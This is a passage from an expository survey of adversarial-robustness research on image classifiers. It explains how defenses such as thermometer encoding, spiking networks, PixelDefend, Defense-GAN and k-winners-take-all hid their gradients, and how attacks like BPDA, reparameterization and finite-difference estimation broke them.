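Athalye and colleagues wrote that the real code is the floor of this function, $\tau(x)_k=\mathrm{floor}(\hat\tau(x)_k)$, but the formula should use the ceiling. For 0.66, the floor of all ten values is 0, which gives the code 0000000000, while the ceiling gives the correct code, 1111110000. The ceiling works for every color value because $x-k/l$ is positive exactly when $x>k/l$. The error doesn't affect the attack, because the attack never rounds $\hat\tau$.

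The stand-in is crude because it can give a slope of 0 to the only bit that matters. At 0.68, an attacker can flip only the seventh bit within the limit, and the stand-in gives that bit a slope of 0. The attacker's gradient is the sum of the network's gradients for the six bits that are already on. This sum is useful only if those gradients help predict the effect of flipping the seventh bit, which seems plausible for bits that represent neighboring brightness levels, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

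It would be a much worse substitute on the forward pass. For an input of 0.66, the network would receive six fractions between 0.06 and 0.56 instead of the six ones it was trained on. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing both passes made their attack on thermometer encoding many times less effective.

### Why training against LS-PGA left a weak network

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.031.

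| Thermometer-encoded network | Under LS-PGA | Under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Without adversarial training | 50% | 0% |
| With adversarial training on LS-PGA images | 80% | 30% |

BPDA reduced the accuracy of a model trained without adversarial training to 1%, even at half the perturbation limit. The encoding alone gave no measurable protection, and the 50% accuracy under LS-PGA was due to the weakness of that attack.

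The 30% in the second row is harder to interpret, because adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy against PGD at the same limit. Adding the encoding had apparently made an adversarially trained network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to LS-PGA, the attack used in training. If an attack misses most of the harmful images near a photograph, the network doesn't learn to resist them. This network learned to resist the images LS-PGA could find but remained vulnerable to others that BPDA found.

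Athalye and colleagues didn't report results for a thermometer-encoded network trained against BPDA. Such a network might have matched or exceeded the 47%, so the comparison shows that this defense was weaker than ordinary adversarial training, but not that the encoding itself does harm.

Buckman and colleagues' own results had already given reason to doubt LS-PGA. Adversarial images made for an ordinary adversarially trained network, without access to the encoded one, cut the encoded network's accuracy to 67%. LS-PGA had full access to the encoded network but cut its accuracy only to 80%.

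### What the designers had already accepted

Buckman and colleagues had no grounds to call BPDA unfair. They claimed robustness to a white-box attacker, who is entitled to know the encoding. Athalye and colleagues kept to the same distance limit and tested the final images on the real encoding. Buckman and colleagues had also accepted that an attacker may search with something other than the real encoding, since LS-PGA searches through blended codes that no image can produce. The two groups differed only over which approximation searches better, and BPDA's is clearly better because it lowers accuracy from 80% to 30%.

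The published figure was still a correct measurement. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% under LS-PGA, and the abstract claimed only accuracy under the strongest white-box attack known at the time. But such a claim becomes outdated when someone publishes a stronger attack. Athalye and colleagues ask that a defense also withstand future attacks within its threat model.

### Firing thresholds and surrogate gradients

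A thermometer code puts its step functions at the input. A binarized network has them throughout, because the designer restricts weights, activations or both to two values, such as −1 and 1, to save memory and computation. Designers usually train such networks by treating each step as if it had a slope of 1 near the threshold. In *Improved Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) studied networks that store numbers with few bits, including binarized ones. They found that gradients vanish in these networks, which gives a "fake sense of robustness". An attacker can thus assign a slope to every step function and still get a gradient so small that the computer stores it as zero.

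Spiking networks imitate biological neurons, which communicate in pulses, and they can run on very little power. Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking the Spike*, describe the usual neuron with a running total $V$, called the membrane potential, and an output $O$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$V_t=I_t+\alpha V_{t-1}-\vartheta\,O_{t-1},\qquad O_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } V_t\ge\vartheta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

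At each time step $t$, the neuron adds $I_t$, the weighted sum of its inputs, to what remains of the previous total. The factor $\alpha$, at most 1, determines how much leaks away. When the total reaches the firing threshold $\vartheta$, the neuron fires a spike and subtracts $\vartheta$ from the total at the next step.

Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\vartheta=1$, and a neuron receives 0.30 at each of eight steps. Its potential goes 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, so it fires at step 4, then again at step 7. An input of 0.31 produces spikes at the same steps, but an input of 0.34 moves them to steps 3 and 6. The smaller change doesn't affect the output, so the true derivative is zero, even though a slightly larger change alters what the next layer receives.

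To train such a network, designers keep the step function on the forward pass and put a surrogate gradient in place of its derivative on the backward pass. Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, trained with a triangular slope:

$$\max(0,\;1-|z|),\qquad z=V-\vartheta$$

A neuron that is 0.1 below its threshold gets a slope of 0.9, since a small increase in its input could make it fire. A neuron 0.7 below gets 0.3, and one 1.2 below gets 0. Another common choice, the arctan slope $1/(1+\pi^2z^2)$, gives 0.91, 0.17 and 0.07 at the same distances and never reaches 0. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) uses the arctan slope for all its neurons.

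The networks in these experiments take ordinary images. The first layer receives each pixel's brightness as the same input at every time step, and spikes appear only after that layer. An attacker can therefore continue the backward pass to the pixels and run PGD as usual, which amounts to BPDA with a surrogate gradient at every neuron.

### How much the attacker's slope matters

Earlier studies had found that training works with many different slopes. Xu and colleagues tested whether the same is true of attacks. They ran Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, with seven slopes on the backward pass and the real network on the forward pass. Each test used 1,000 images that the network classified correctly before the attack. The table gives the share it misclassified afterward, with perturbations limited to 0.031.

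| Attacker's slope | Trained from scratch, CIFAR-10 | Converted from an ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | HIRE-SNN defense, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctan | 94.6% | 94.1% | 95.4% |
| Complementary error function | 90.6% | 93.1% | 95.8% |
| Piecewise linear | 89.9% | 93.5% | 95.9% |
| Sigmoid | 78.8% | 41.7% | 37.9% |
| Rectangular | 75.1% | 90.2% | 94.9% |
| Piecewise exponential | 19.6% | 21.8% | 26.2% |
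| Fast sigmoid | 17.4% | 83.5% | 80.8% |

The paper's text gives 64.6% for the arctan slope in the first column. That must be a misprint, because the same attack reached 91.3% at a smaller limit.

A researcher who picked the fast sigmoid for the network trained from scratch would have reported that 83% of the images survived, although about 5% survived when the attack used the arctan slope. No slope is always best. The piecewise exponential does badly in all three columns but was the best choice against a spiking ResNet on ImageNet, where it fooled 70.4% of images at a limit of 0.0062, compared with 35.1% for the rectangular slope.

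HIRE-SNN, in the last column, is a form of adversarial training made for spiking networks. Xu and colleagues also attacked it with a slope labelled STDB, after the training method that HIRE-SNN uses, so it is presumably the slope the defender used. The STDB slope was the strongest of all on CIFAR-10, at 98.5%, but it reached only 68.0% on CIFAR-100, where the piecewise linear slope reached 95.9%.

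Özdenizci and Legenstein point out that earlier papers had tested spiking defenses only with the slope used in training. They instead attacked every image with 19 versions of the backward pass: triangular, exponential and rectangular slopes of various widths and heights, plus three cruder approximations. They counted an image as robust only if every attack on it failed. SNN-RAT, then the leading spiking defense, had a reported robust accuracy of 21.16% on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Özdenizci and Legenstein reproduced that figure with the training slope, but measured 13.47% with the full set. A stronger targeted attack lowered it to 7.69%.

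They applied the same test to their own defense, which converts an adversarially trained ordinary network into a spiking one and then fine-tunes it. The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a single-step gradient attack at the same limit.

| Attacker's backward pass | SNN-RAT | One of the converted networks |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.74% | 91.39% |
| Triangle of width 1 (the training slope) | 45.01% | 71.50% |
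| Triangle of width 2 | 39.27% | 82.94% |
| Triangle of width 0.25 | 90.15% | 51.03% |
| Best of all 19 for each image | 32.80% | 41.42% |

With the training slope, the converted network appears to be 26 points ahead. A narrow triangle makes SNN-RAT look almost immune and reverses the order. With the full set, the converted network is about 9 points ahead. Someone comparing defenses with a single slope could unintentionally get almost any ranking.

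The identity approximation is effective against JPEG and rounding, but it only reduced SNN-RAT's accuracy to 90.14%, barely below its accuracy without an attack. A likely reason is that it assigns a slope of 1 to every neuron, however far the neuron is from its threshold. With preprocessing, the approximation introduces this kind of error once, at the input, but in a spiking network it does so at every layer and time step.

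Another way to get a gradient is to ignore the timing of individual spikes and differentiate the average firing rate. In the toy neuron, an input of 0.30 gives two spikes in eight steps, and over a long run the rate approaches 0.30. The rate therefore rises smoothly with the input even though each spike is all or nothing. The rate gradient approximation (RGA) attack of 2023 uses this idea. Özdenizci and Legenstein's full set of attacks was a stronger test. One of the converted CIFAR-10 networks kept 26.51% accuracy under RGA and 19.65% under the full set.

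Some later evaluations have adopted the stricter practice. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attacking with the training slope alone may "give a false sense of security". Its tests use several slopes, add RGA for one dataset, and include a query-only attack as a further check.

Özdenizci and Legenstein also compared white-box and transfer attacks, the test that had exposed LS-PGA as weak. One converted network kept 13.18% accuracy under their white-box attack, 42.27% on images made for a similar network, and 29.81% on images made for the ordinary network it came from. White-box access helped the attacker, as it should, but this doesn't rule out that another surrogate slope would make the attack stronger.

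### The argument from the defender's own training

Designers of spiking defenses tend to accept these attacks. *Robust Stable Spiking Neural Networks* (2024), which proposes a defense, describes attackers who replace the step function with surrogate functions. Designers who train their networks with a surrogate can hardly call its slope meaningless in an attack, because they rely on it themselves to find changes to the weights that will lower the loss. Continuing the same backward pass to the pixels shows which changes to the image will raise the loss.

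This is a good reply to a defender who says that approximate gradients are illegitimate in principle, but a poor reason to trust any particular attack. Training adjusts one set of weights over many thousands of images, so errors in the gradient can average out, while an attack has only a few dozen steps on a single image. Xu and colleagues' results show how much worse approximate gradients can work for attacks than for training.

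The argument also doesn't address what the attacker can access. A trained network runs without its surrogate, so someone who obtains the finished model may not know which slope the designer used, and a threat model could keep the training procedure secret. That secrecy protects very little. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) presents an attack for this case, which chooses a slope from the membrane potentials in the network under attack. It reached 100% success on ImageNet without using the designer's slope. The slope that worked best for Xu and colleagues against HIRE-SNN on CIFAR-100 also differed from the designer's.

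The attack's legitimacy does not depend on how the defender trained the network. A designer can copy the weights of an ordinary network into spiking neurons and adjust the thresholds without using a surrogate gradient at any stage. The resulting network has the same step functions as one trained with surrogates, and an attacker could find misclassified images in the same way. Those images count as successful attacks because the real spiking network misclassifies them and they are within the permitted distance of the originals. The same holds when the input consists of spikes, as with cameras that record only changes in brightness. *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) also uses surrogate gradients on such inputs, but measures the size of a change by the share of input spikes that the attacker flips.

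In this literature, approximating gradients has mostly made defenses look stronger than they are. SNN-RAT's published accuracy was too high because its designers attacked it with only one slope, and thermometer encoding's was too high because its designers used LS-PGA. In both cases the designers had also trained against the approximation they later used for testing. Users of such a defense have more reason to object to the gradients used in the original evaluations than to those used in the later attacks.

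## PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Purification defenses try to remove adversarial changes from an image by rebuilding it with a generative model before classifying it. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, which predate purifiers that use diffusion models, were among the defenses that Athalye and colleagues attacked in 2018. Both run a long loop of computation for every image, which their designers thought an attacker could not realistically differentiate. The attackers avoided differentiating the loop, but against Defense-GAN their most elegant method worked only on an idealized version of the defense.

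### How PixelDefend rebuilds an image

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, start from the hypothesis that adversarial images are improbable. To measure this they use a PixelCNN, a network that goes through an image row by row and predicts each color value from the values before it. The probability of a whole image is the product of these predictions:

$$p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

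On CIFAR-10, adversarial images typically scored several orders of magnitude below clean ones.

PixelDefend searches for the most probable image close to the input. An exact search is intractable, so it goes through the color values in order and greedily replaces each one with the value within a fixed distance (16 brightness levels on CIFAR-10) that is most probable under the PixelCNN. An input value of 120, for example, can become any value from 104 to 136. Each choice affects the predictions for later values, so the last of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image depends on a chain of 3,071 earlier choices.

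In their main experiments, Song and colleagues made adversarial images against the classifier alone and then purified them. With changes of up to 8 levels, their strongest attack reduced an ordinary ResNet's accuracy to 0% without PixelDefend and 46% with it. Accuracy was 69% when PixelDefend was combined with a simple form of adversarial training.

They also considered an attack on the purifier and classifier together, and gave three reasons to think it would fail:

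- They unrolled the purification loop into one very deep network and attacked that. The gradients vanished, and the attack returned the original images unchanged. It took about 10 hours to process 100 images.
- A standard gradient-based optimizer could not find more probable images. From most starting points it made the image less probable.
- The PixelCNN and the classifier were trained separately, so a change that makes an image more probable has little to do with a change that causes an error.

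The first result shows that this attack got stuck, much as PGD does on a rounding function. The other two depend on the assumption that the attacker has to make the image more probable, but the attacker only needs the classifier to mislabel whatever PixelDefend returns. Song and colleagues did not claim to have settled the matter. They invited attacks and said they would release their code.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce a classifier's accuracy from 95% on clean images to 9% at the same limit of about 8 levels. PixelDefend was also the defense for which the attack failed completely when the stand-in replaced the purifier on both the forward and backward passes. Adding PixelDefend to a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method did not make it more robust.

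BPDA solved the problem of vanishing gradients, but the attack is still slow because every step runs the purifier. Song and colleagues reported that the purifier processes 3.6 images per second. At that rate, 1,000 steps take about 4.6 minutes per image, compared with 6 minutes for their own failed attack. Slowing an attack is a poor defense in any case, since, as Athalye and colleagues argue, a model that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

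### How Defense-GAN rebuilds an image

A generative adversarial network (GAN) includes a generator $G$, which turns a short list of numbers $z$, the latent code, into an image. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, expected clean images to lie close to something the generator can produce and adversarial images to lie farther away. Their defense therefore looks for the generator output nearest to the input,

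$$z^*=\arg\min_z\|G(z)-x\|_2^2,$$

and gives $G(z^*)$ to the classifier. This step is a projection onto the generator's range, the set of all images it can produce. No formula gives the best $z$, so Defense-GAN runs gradient descent, usually for 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, and keeps the closest result.

The threat model is generous. The white-box attacker knows the classifier and the defense and may compute gradients through both, and in the strictest version also knows the random starting points. Samangouei and colleagues nevertheless expected the loop to stop such an attacker. If $z_k$ is the latent code after $k$ steps of size $\eta$, then

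$$\frac{\partial z_{k+1}}{\partial x}=(I-\eta H_k)\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}+2\eta J_G(z_k)^\top$$

where $J_G$ is the generator's matrix of derivatives and $H_k$ contains the second derivatives of the reconstruction error. After 200 steps, the earliest contributions have passed through 199 factors of the form $I-\eta H_k$, which can shrink them to nothing or blow them up. The computation is also expensive, and Samangouei and colleagues call it "increasingly prohibitive" as the number of steps grows.

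As evidence, they reported that accuracy on MNIST under a single-step white-box attack rose from 94.7% with 25 steps to 98.8% with 200. But more steps also improve the reconstruction of clean images. For another of their classifiers, accuracy without any attack rose from 92.7% to 98.6% over the same range. Much of the apparent gain in robustness may just come from better reconstruction.

Their own results are a clearer warning sign. The table shows one classifier's accuracy behind Defense-GAN under single-step attacks that change each pixel by at most 0.3. The black-box attacker trained a substitute network on the target's outputs for queried inputs.

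| Dataset | White-box attack | Black-box, first substitute | Black-box, second substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.8% | 93.1% | 91.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 87.9% | 58.6% | 47.9% |

A white-box attacker could have built the same substitutes, so they should never do worse than a black-box attacker. Judging by the second substitute alone, Defense-GAN's white-box accuracy on Fashion-MNIST is 40 points too high. A white-box attack with no limit on the size of the change fooled Defense-GAN at most 30% of the time, which Athalye and colleagues identified as another symptom on their list. They concluded that unrolling the loop breaks the gradients.

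### Reparameterization

Suppose a purifier $g$ sits in front of a classifier $f$, and the attacker cannot usefully differentiate $g$. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the purifier leaves alone:

$$g(h(z))=h(z)\quad\text{for every } z$$

Now let the attacker submit only images of the form $x'=h(z)$. The defended system returns

$$f(g(x'))=f(g(h(z)))=f(h(z))$$

The gradient with respect to $z$ is $J_h(z)^\top\nabla f$, with $\nabla f$ evaluated at $h(z)$. The purifier no longer appears in the formula, so computing the gradient requires differentiating only $h$ and the classifier. Unlike BPDA, this involves no approximation as long as the condition on $h$ holds.

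Defense-GAN supplies a suitable $h$, namely its own generator. If an image is already $G(z)$, the nearest generator output is the image itself, at distance zero, so a perfect projector would return it unchanged. The attacker starts from the latent code that best reproduces the original photograph $x$ and minimizes

$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the new image close to $x$. The second is small when the classifier gets the label wrong, and $c$ sets the balance between them.

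Searching over latent codes restricts the attacker. The threat model permits every image within the distance limit, but this attacker can submit only those that the generator can also produce. Any successful attack is therefore one that the threat model already allowed.

An attacker who uses reparameterization may miss adversarial examples, which favors the defender, because the attacker can submit only images that the generator can produce. As a toy example, suppose images have two pixels and the generator can produce only images whose pixels are equal. The projector then replaces both pixels with their average. Suppose also that the classifier changes its answer when the first pixel of the rebuilt image passes 0.5, and that the original image is (0.46, 0.50). The projector turns this image into (0.48, 0.48). An unrestricted attacker can change the answer by raising both pixels by slightly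 more than 0.02, an $\ell_2$ change of about 0.028. An attacker who uses reparameterization has to submit two equal pixels just above 0.50, an $\ell_2$ change of about 0.040.

The attacker does need the generator, or a good copy of it. Samangouei and colleagues' white-box attacker has it.

### The perfect projector and the real one

Athalye and colleagues ran this search on MNIST and found an adversarial image among the generator's outputs every time. The average change, measured as the $\ell_2$ norm divided by the number of pixels (784), was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for a classifier with no defense. Each image took less than a minute, even with 50,000 steps, because the attack passes through the generator only once per step.

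A perfect projector would have left all these images unchanged, and the classifier would have mislabeled them. The condition $g(h(z))=h(z)$ did not hold for the real Defense-GAN, because its gradient descent stops after a fixed number of steps and can settle on a poor answer. It returned images that were close to the submitted ones but not identical, so the attack failed.

Defense-GAN's projection can be rough, whereas a perfect projector would give the same answer from any starting point. In Samangouei and colleagues' tests, Defense-GAN classified only 70.4% of clean MNIST digits correctly with 100 steps and one starting point, compared with 99.7% with 20 starting points.

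Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real projector with BPDA. The attack succeeded on 45% of the images, leaving 55% accuracy, with changes of up to 0.0051. That corresponds to an $\ell_2$ distance of $0.0051\times784\approx4.0$, or a root-mean-square change of about 0.14 per pixel. The same paper lists 0.005 for the image transformations, but that figure is a root-mean-square change, so it is almost 30 times smaller. Samangouei and colleagues would have little reason to object to a distance of 4.0, since their own single-step attacks allowed $\ell_2$ distances up to $0.3\times28=8.4$, and they also tested an attack with no limit.

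The 55% could be explained in two ways. The projector's errors might have protected those images from every permitted change, or BPDA might have been too weak to find changes that would fool the classifier. Athalye and colleagues considered Defense-GAN only partially broken, and in a 2018 conference talk Carlini presented breaking it fully as an open challenge.

### Later attacks on Defense-GAN

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, met that challenge in a 2019 revision of their paper. They kept the search over latent codes but prepared for the projector's errors. If Defense-GAN returns an image near $G(z)$ rather than $G(z)$ itself, the attacker should choose a $z$ for which the nearby images are misclassified too. They therefore added random noise $\tau$, scaled to a fixed length $\sigma$, and maximized the average loss:

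$$\max_z\;\mathbb{E}_\tau\!\left[\mathcal{L}\!\left(f\!\left(G(z)+\sigma\frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\right),y\right)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{\|G(z)-x\|_2}{784}\le0.0051$$

This attack combines reparameterization with expectation over transformation, using 100 noise draws at each step. The noise is a rough model of the projector's errors, which aren't uniform in all directions, but it only guides the search. Jalal and colleagues tested the finished images on Defense-GAN itself and measured their changes from the original test digits.

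| Attack on MNIST | Projector | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search over latent codes | Perfect (hypothetical) | 0% |
| BPDA | 20,000 steps, 20 starts | 55% |
| Latent search with noise | 20,000 steps, 20 starts | 3% |
| Latent search with noise | 200 steps, 10 starts | 5% |

So most of the 55% was due to a weak attack. The last row matters because Athalye and colleagues had tested Defense-GAN with 20,000 steps per start, while its designers recommended 200. More steps can hurt the defense because the reconstruction begins to reproduce the adversarial noise. In the designers' black-box tests, accuracy peaked at 93.3% with 400 steps and fell to 90.8% with 1,600. A defender could reasonably have objected that the 55% came from a different configuration, but that objection doesn't apply to the 5% result.

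The 5% figure is slightly less certain than the 3%. With only 200 steps, the reconstruction varies from run to run, and Jalal and colleagues tried six noise levels for each image, so some images that fooled the defense once might not fool it again. That could account for a few percentage points, but hardly for the difference between 5% and the 90% or more that the designers had reported.

Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, explain Defense-GAN's missing gradient by noting that many inputs share the same nearest generator output. They infer that the projection's derivative is very small almost everywhere. That inference is too strong, because the projection cancels only changes that point away from the generator's range. In the two-pixel example, raising either pixel by 0.02 raises the rebuilt pixels by 0.01, a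 slope of 0.5. An ideal projector can therefore have a useful derivative, and the harder problem is obtaining it from the loop.

Two of Defense-GAN's designers adopted the attackers' methods soon afterward. In *Invert and Defend*, Lin, Samangouei and colleagues (2019) trained an encoder $I$ that estimates an image's latent code in one pass. They used it to give the projection loop a better starting point and to attack projection defenses through the gradient of $f(G(I(x)))$. They call this attack reparameterization, although it keeps $x$ as the variable and works more like BPDA with a learned approximation of the projection. They acknowledge that earlier work on these purifiers either had not considered end-to-end attacks or had not made them work. They tested their own defense against both BPDA and the encoder-based attack, and raised no objection to approximate gradients.

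### Whether beating an ideal version counts

Neither defense's designers can complain much about the attacker's access. Song and colleagues tried end-to-end attacks on PixelDefend themselves and asked for more, and Samangouei and colleagues let the attacker know even Defense-GAN's random starting points. The fairness of the 0% accuracy result against a perfect projector is harder to judge, because nobody had deployed such a projector or claimed to have one.

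The 0% figure doesn't count as a measure of robust accuracy. A defense is the program that runs, including its errors, and the real Defense-GAN classified those images correctly. Researchers must score the final image on the real defense, and here that rule works against the attackers. Athalye and colleagues followed it, reporting 55% for Defense-GAN in their summary table and mentioning only in a note that the principle behind the defense has 0% accuracy.

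Jalal and colleagues got a similar result with photographs of faces. They searched for pairs of nearly identical generator outputs that a gender classifier labeled differently. For every pair they found, the complete system gave both images the same label. They too attributed this to the imperfect projection.

The idealized attack is still strong evidence against the designers' explanation. Samangouei and colleagues argued that adversarial images lie away from the generator's range and that projection removes what makes them harmful. The attack finds adversarial images inside that range, which refutes this claim. Such images would also undermine the paper's proposed detector, which flags an image that differs too much from its reconstruction. A perfect projector would reconstruct them exactly, so the detector would be less likely to flag them than ordinary photographs.

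If the principle doesn't protect the classifier, any remaining protection must come from the projector's errors. A designer may rely on those errors, as others rely on deliberate randomness, but the claim is then about a defense with a particular number of steps and starting points. The designer also has an awkward incentive not to improve the projector, because a more accurate one would bring the defense closer to the version that the simpler attack breaks every time.

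## The k-winners-take-all network

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN were designed to remove adversarial changes, and their awkward gradients were a further obstacle for the attacker. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) proposes a defense that relies entirely on that obstacle. Adversarial examples would still exist, but the defense changes one component of the network so that an attacker who follows the gradient would struggle to find them.

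### An activation full of jumps

Most networks pass each neuron's value through an activation function before the next layer uses it. The usual choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and treats every neuron separately. The k-winners-take-all activation (k-WTA) compares all the values $y$ in a layer, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values of } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

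The designer picks a sparsity ratio $\gamma$, and a layer with $N$ values keeps $k=\lfloor\gamma N\rfloor$ of them. Xiao and colleagues got their best results with $\gamma$ near 0.1, which sets about nine values in ten to zero.

Suppose a layer has three neurons with values 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10, and $k=1$. The layer keeps the 0.50 and sets the other two values to zero. A neuron in the next layer gives the first neuron a weight of 3 and the second a weight of −2, so it receives $3\times0.50=1.50$. If a tiny change to the image raises the second value to 0.51, the layer keeps that value instead, and the next neuron receives $-2\times0.51=-1.02$. The gradient at the original image does not reflect this jump, because the slope is zero for any neuron whose value is set to zero.

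As long as the same neurons win in every layer, the network's scores are a linear function of the image, with an ordinary gradient. The gradient that Xiao and colleagues call undefined is undefined only at a jump, where the winning neurons change. Everywhere else, backpropagation gives the correct slope, but that slope holds only until the next jump. In a deep network, a change of winners in one layer also changes the inputs to the next layer, which can change the winners there too.

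Their first theorem concerns how close together the jumps are. It describes a single layer with $m$ inputs, $l$ outputs and random weights. Brightening a whole image by a constant factor leaves the winners the same, so the theorem measures only $d$, the part of a change that is perpendicular to the image. If $d^2/\|x\|_2^2\ge\beta$ and

$$l\ge\Omega\!\left(\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\,\log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\right)$$

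then the set of winners changes with a probability of at least $1-2^{-m}$. The symbol $\Omega$ stands for an unspecified constant factor. The wider the layer, the smaller the change that is enough to reshuffle it.

The guarantee is loose for networks of ordinary size. Moving every color value of a typical CIFAR-10 image up or down by 0.031 gives a $\beta$ of about 0.004. With 3,072 inputs and $\gamma=0.1$, the expression inside the brackets is then about 120 million, while the first layer of a standard ResNet-18 for such images has 65,536 outputs. Measurements on trained networks show that jumps are still dense in narrower layers. But the theorem is only about which neurons win. It doesn't rule out adversarial examples or imply that the loss lacks an overall slope when an attacker averages over many jumps.

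Xiao and colleagues trained these networks with ordinary backpropagation, without a surrogate gradient. Their second theorem helps explain why this works. In a very wide layer, different training images activate almost separate sets of neurons, so adjusting the weights changes the winners for only a few images at a time. Summing the loss over many images then smooths out the jumps these changes cause. So the argument that spiking defenses themselves rely on surrogate gradients does not apply to these networks.

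### The case for hiding adversarial examples

Xiao and colleagues cite research suggesting that any classifier with high accuracy has adversarial examples. If designers can't remove all of these examples, they might do better to make them "evasive rather than eliminated".

They knew that Athalye and colleagues had broken other defenses that hid the gradient, and they gave two reasons why theirs would hold. First, they knew of no smooth approximation of k-WTA that BPDA could use. Second, even with one, an attacker would have to use it in every layer, and the errors would build up until the estimated gradient was useless. This was a reasonable argument. A layer with nine-tenths of its values removed resembles the original layer much less than a JPEG resembles the original photograph. The identity approximation's failure against a spiking network also suggests that errors recurring in every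 layer can ruin an attack.

The first results supported them. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.031, k-WTA raised accuracy under their strongest attack from 0.0% to 13.1% with standard training, and from 43.6% to 50.7% with adversarial training. Accuracy on clean images fell by 4 or 5 points. They also checked for a standard warning sign by making adversarial images on other networks, including an independently trained copy of the target. Those images fooled k-WTA less often than the white-box attacks did, as should happen if the gradients are useful. But all these black-box tests relied on transfer, and none searched for adversarial images by querying the k-WTA network itself.

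### How averaging recovers a direction

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defenses, nearly all of which their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues included k-WTA because a defense that succeeded by deliberately masking its gradients would contradict conventional wisdom.

They first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the 40 in the original evaluation. The loss fluctuated wildly without reliably improving, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted how the classifier's scores changed as the image moved by at most 0.1% in a random direction. The plot showed flat stretches separated by jumps. The gradient describes the slope of the current stretch, but most of the change happens at the jumps.

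An attacker can deal with this by measuring the slope over a wider area. Let $\delta$ be random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel. The average loss over nearby images is

$$L_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_\delta\,L(x+\delta)$$

This average changes smoothly even if $L$ jumps. Moving $x$ slightly moves the whole cloud of nearby images, so a few more of them cross each jump. Its gradient is

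$$\nabla L_\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\delta\,L(x+\delta)\big]\approx\frac{1}{M\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\big[L(x+\delta_j)-L(x-\delta_j)\big]\,\delta_j$$

The attacker measures the loss on $M$ images, perturbed in pairs of opposite directions, then sums the directions, weighting each by how much it raised the loss. The formula contains no derivative of the network.

Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 perturbations at each of 100 steps, with a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the perturbation limit. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the network with standard training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the one with adversarial training.

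The longer version of Tramèr and colleagues' paper gives a different formula, which averages the gradients at the nearby images instead of comparing losses. The two methods agree for smooth functions but not for functions with jumps. With plain rounding, for example, every gradient is zero, so the average is too, but comparing losses recovers the overall slope. In the conference version, they write that they used finite differences, meaning differences between loss values. That fits their explanation of why PGD failed, so the longer version's formula is probably a mistake.

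The attack avoids the buildup of errors because it measures the whole network from input to output instead of approximating individual layers. Xiao and colleagues may still be right that k-WTA has no good smooth substitute, a question Tramèr and colleagues leave to readers as an exercise. But Xiao and colleagues also predicted that "any gradient-estimation-based attack" would fail, and this one succeeded.

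The designers of k-WTA have little basis for calling the attack unfair. They presented k-WTA mainly as a defense against gradient-based attacks, but they also claimed that it improved worst-case robustness and expected it to withstand attackers who estimate gradients. The attack stayed within the same perturbation limit and needed less access than a white-box attacker has. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defenses they attacked. One team didn't reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

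Adversarial training without k-WTA had kept 43.6% accuracy under Xiao and colleagues' own attacks, so adding k-WTA apparently removed almost all of that robustness. The likely cause is that the attack used during training was weak, as with thermometer encoding. Tramèr and colleagues also suspect that the jumps create new adversarial examples where an ordinary network would be confidently correct.

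AutoAttack, a fixed suite that combines versions of PGD with a random search, reduced k-WTA's accuracy only to 19%, while the tailored attack reduced it to 0%. Reviewers had asked whether such suites make tailored attacks unnecessary, and the attackers replied by describing how to make a suite overestimate robustness. If the suite's query-based attacks already fail on a defense, adding a rounding layer to stop PGD gives the defense a high robustness score, although the layer adds no protection and an attacker can easily get around it.

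### Searching with outputs alone

The attack on k-WTA belongs to a family of searches that use only a model's outputs. People often call them black-box attacks, but a white-box attacker can use them too. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned an older optimization method, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), into such an attack. At each step, the attacker draws a random vector $v$ whose entries are all 1 or −1, and estimates the gradient of the loss as

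$$g=\frac{L(x+\delta v)-L(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\,v$$

Here $\delta$ is a small fixed number. The attacker averages several estimates and uses the result in PGD in place of the gradient.

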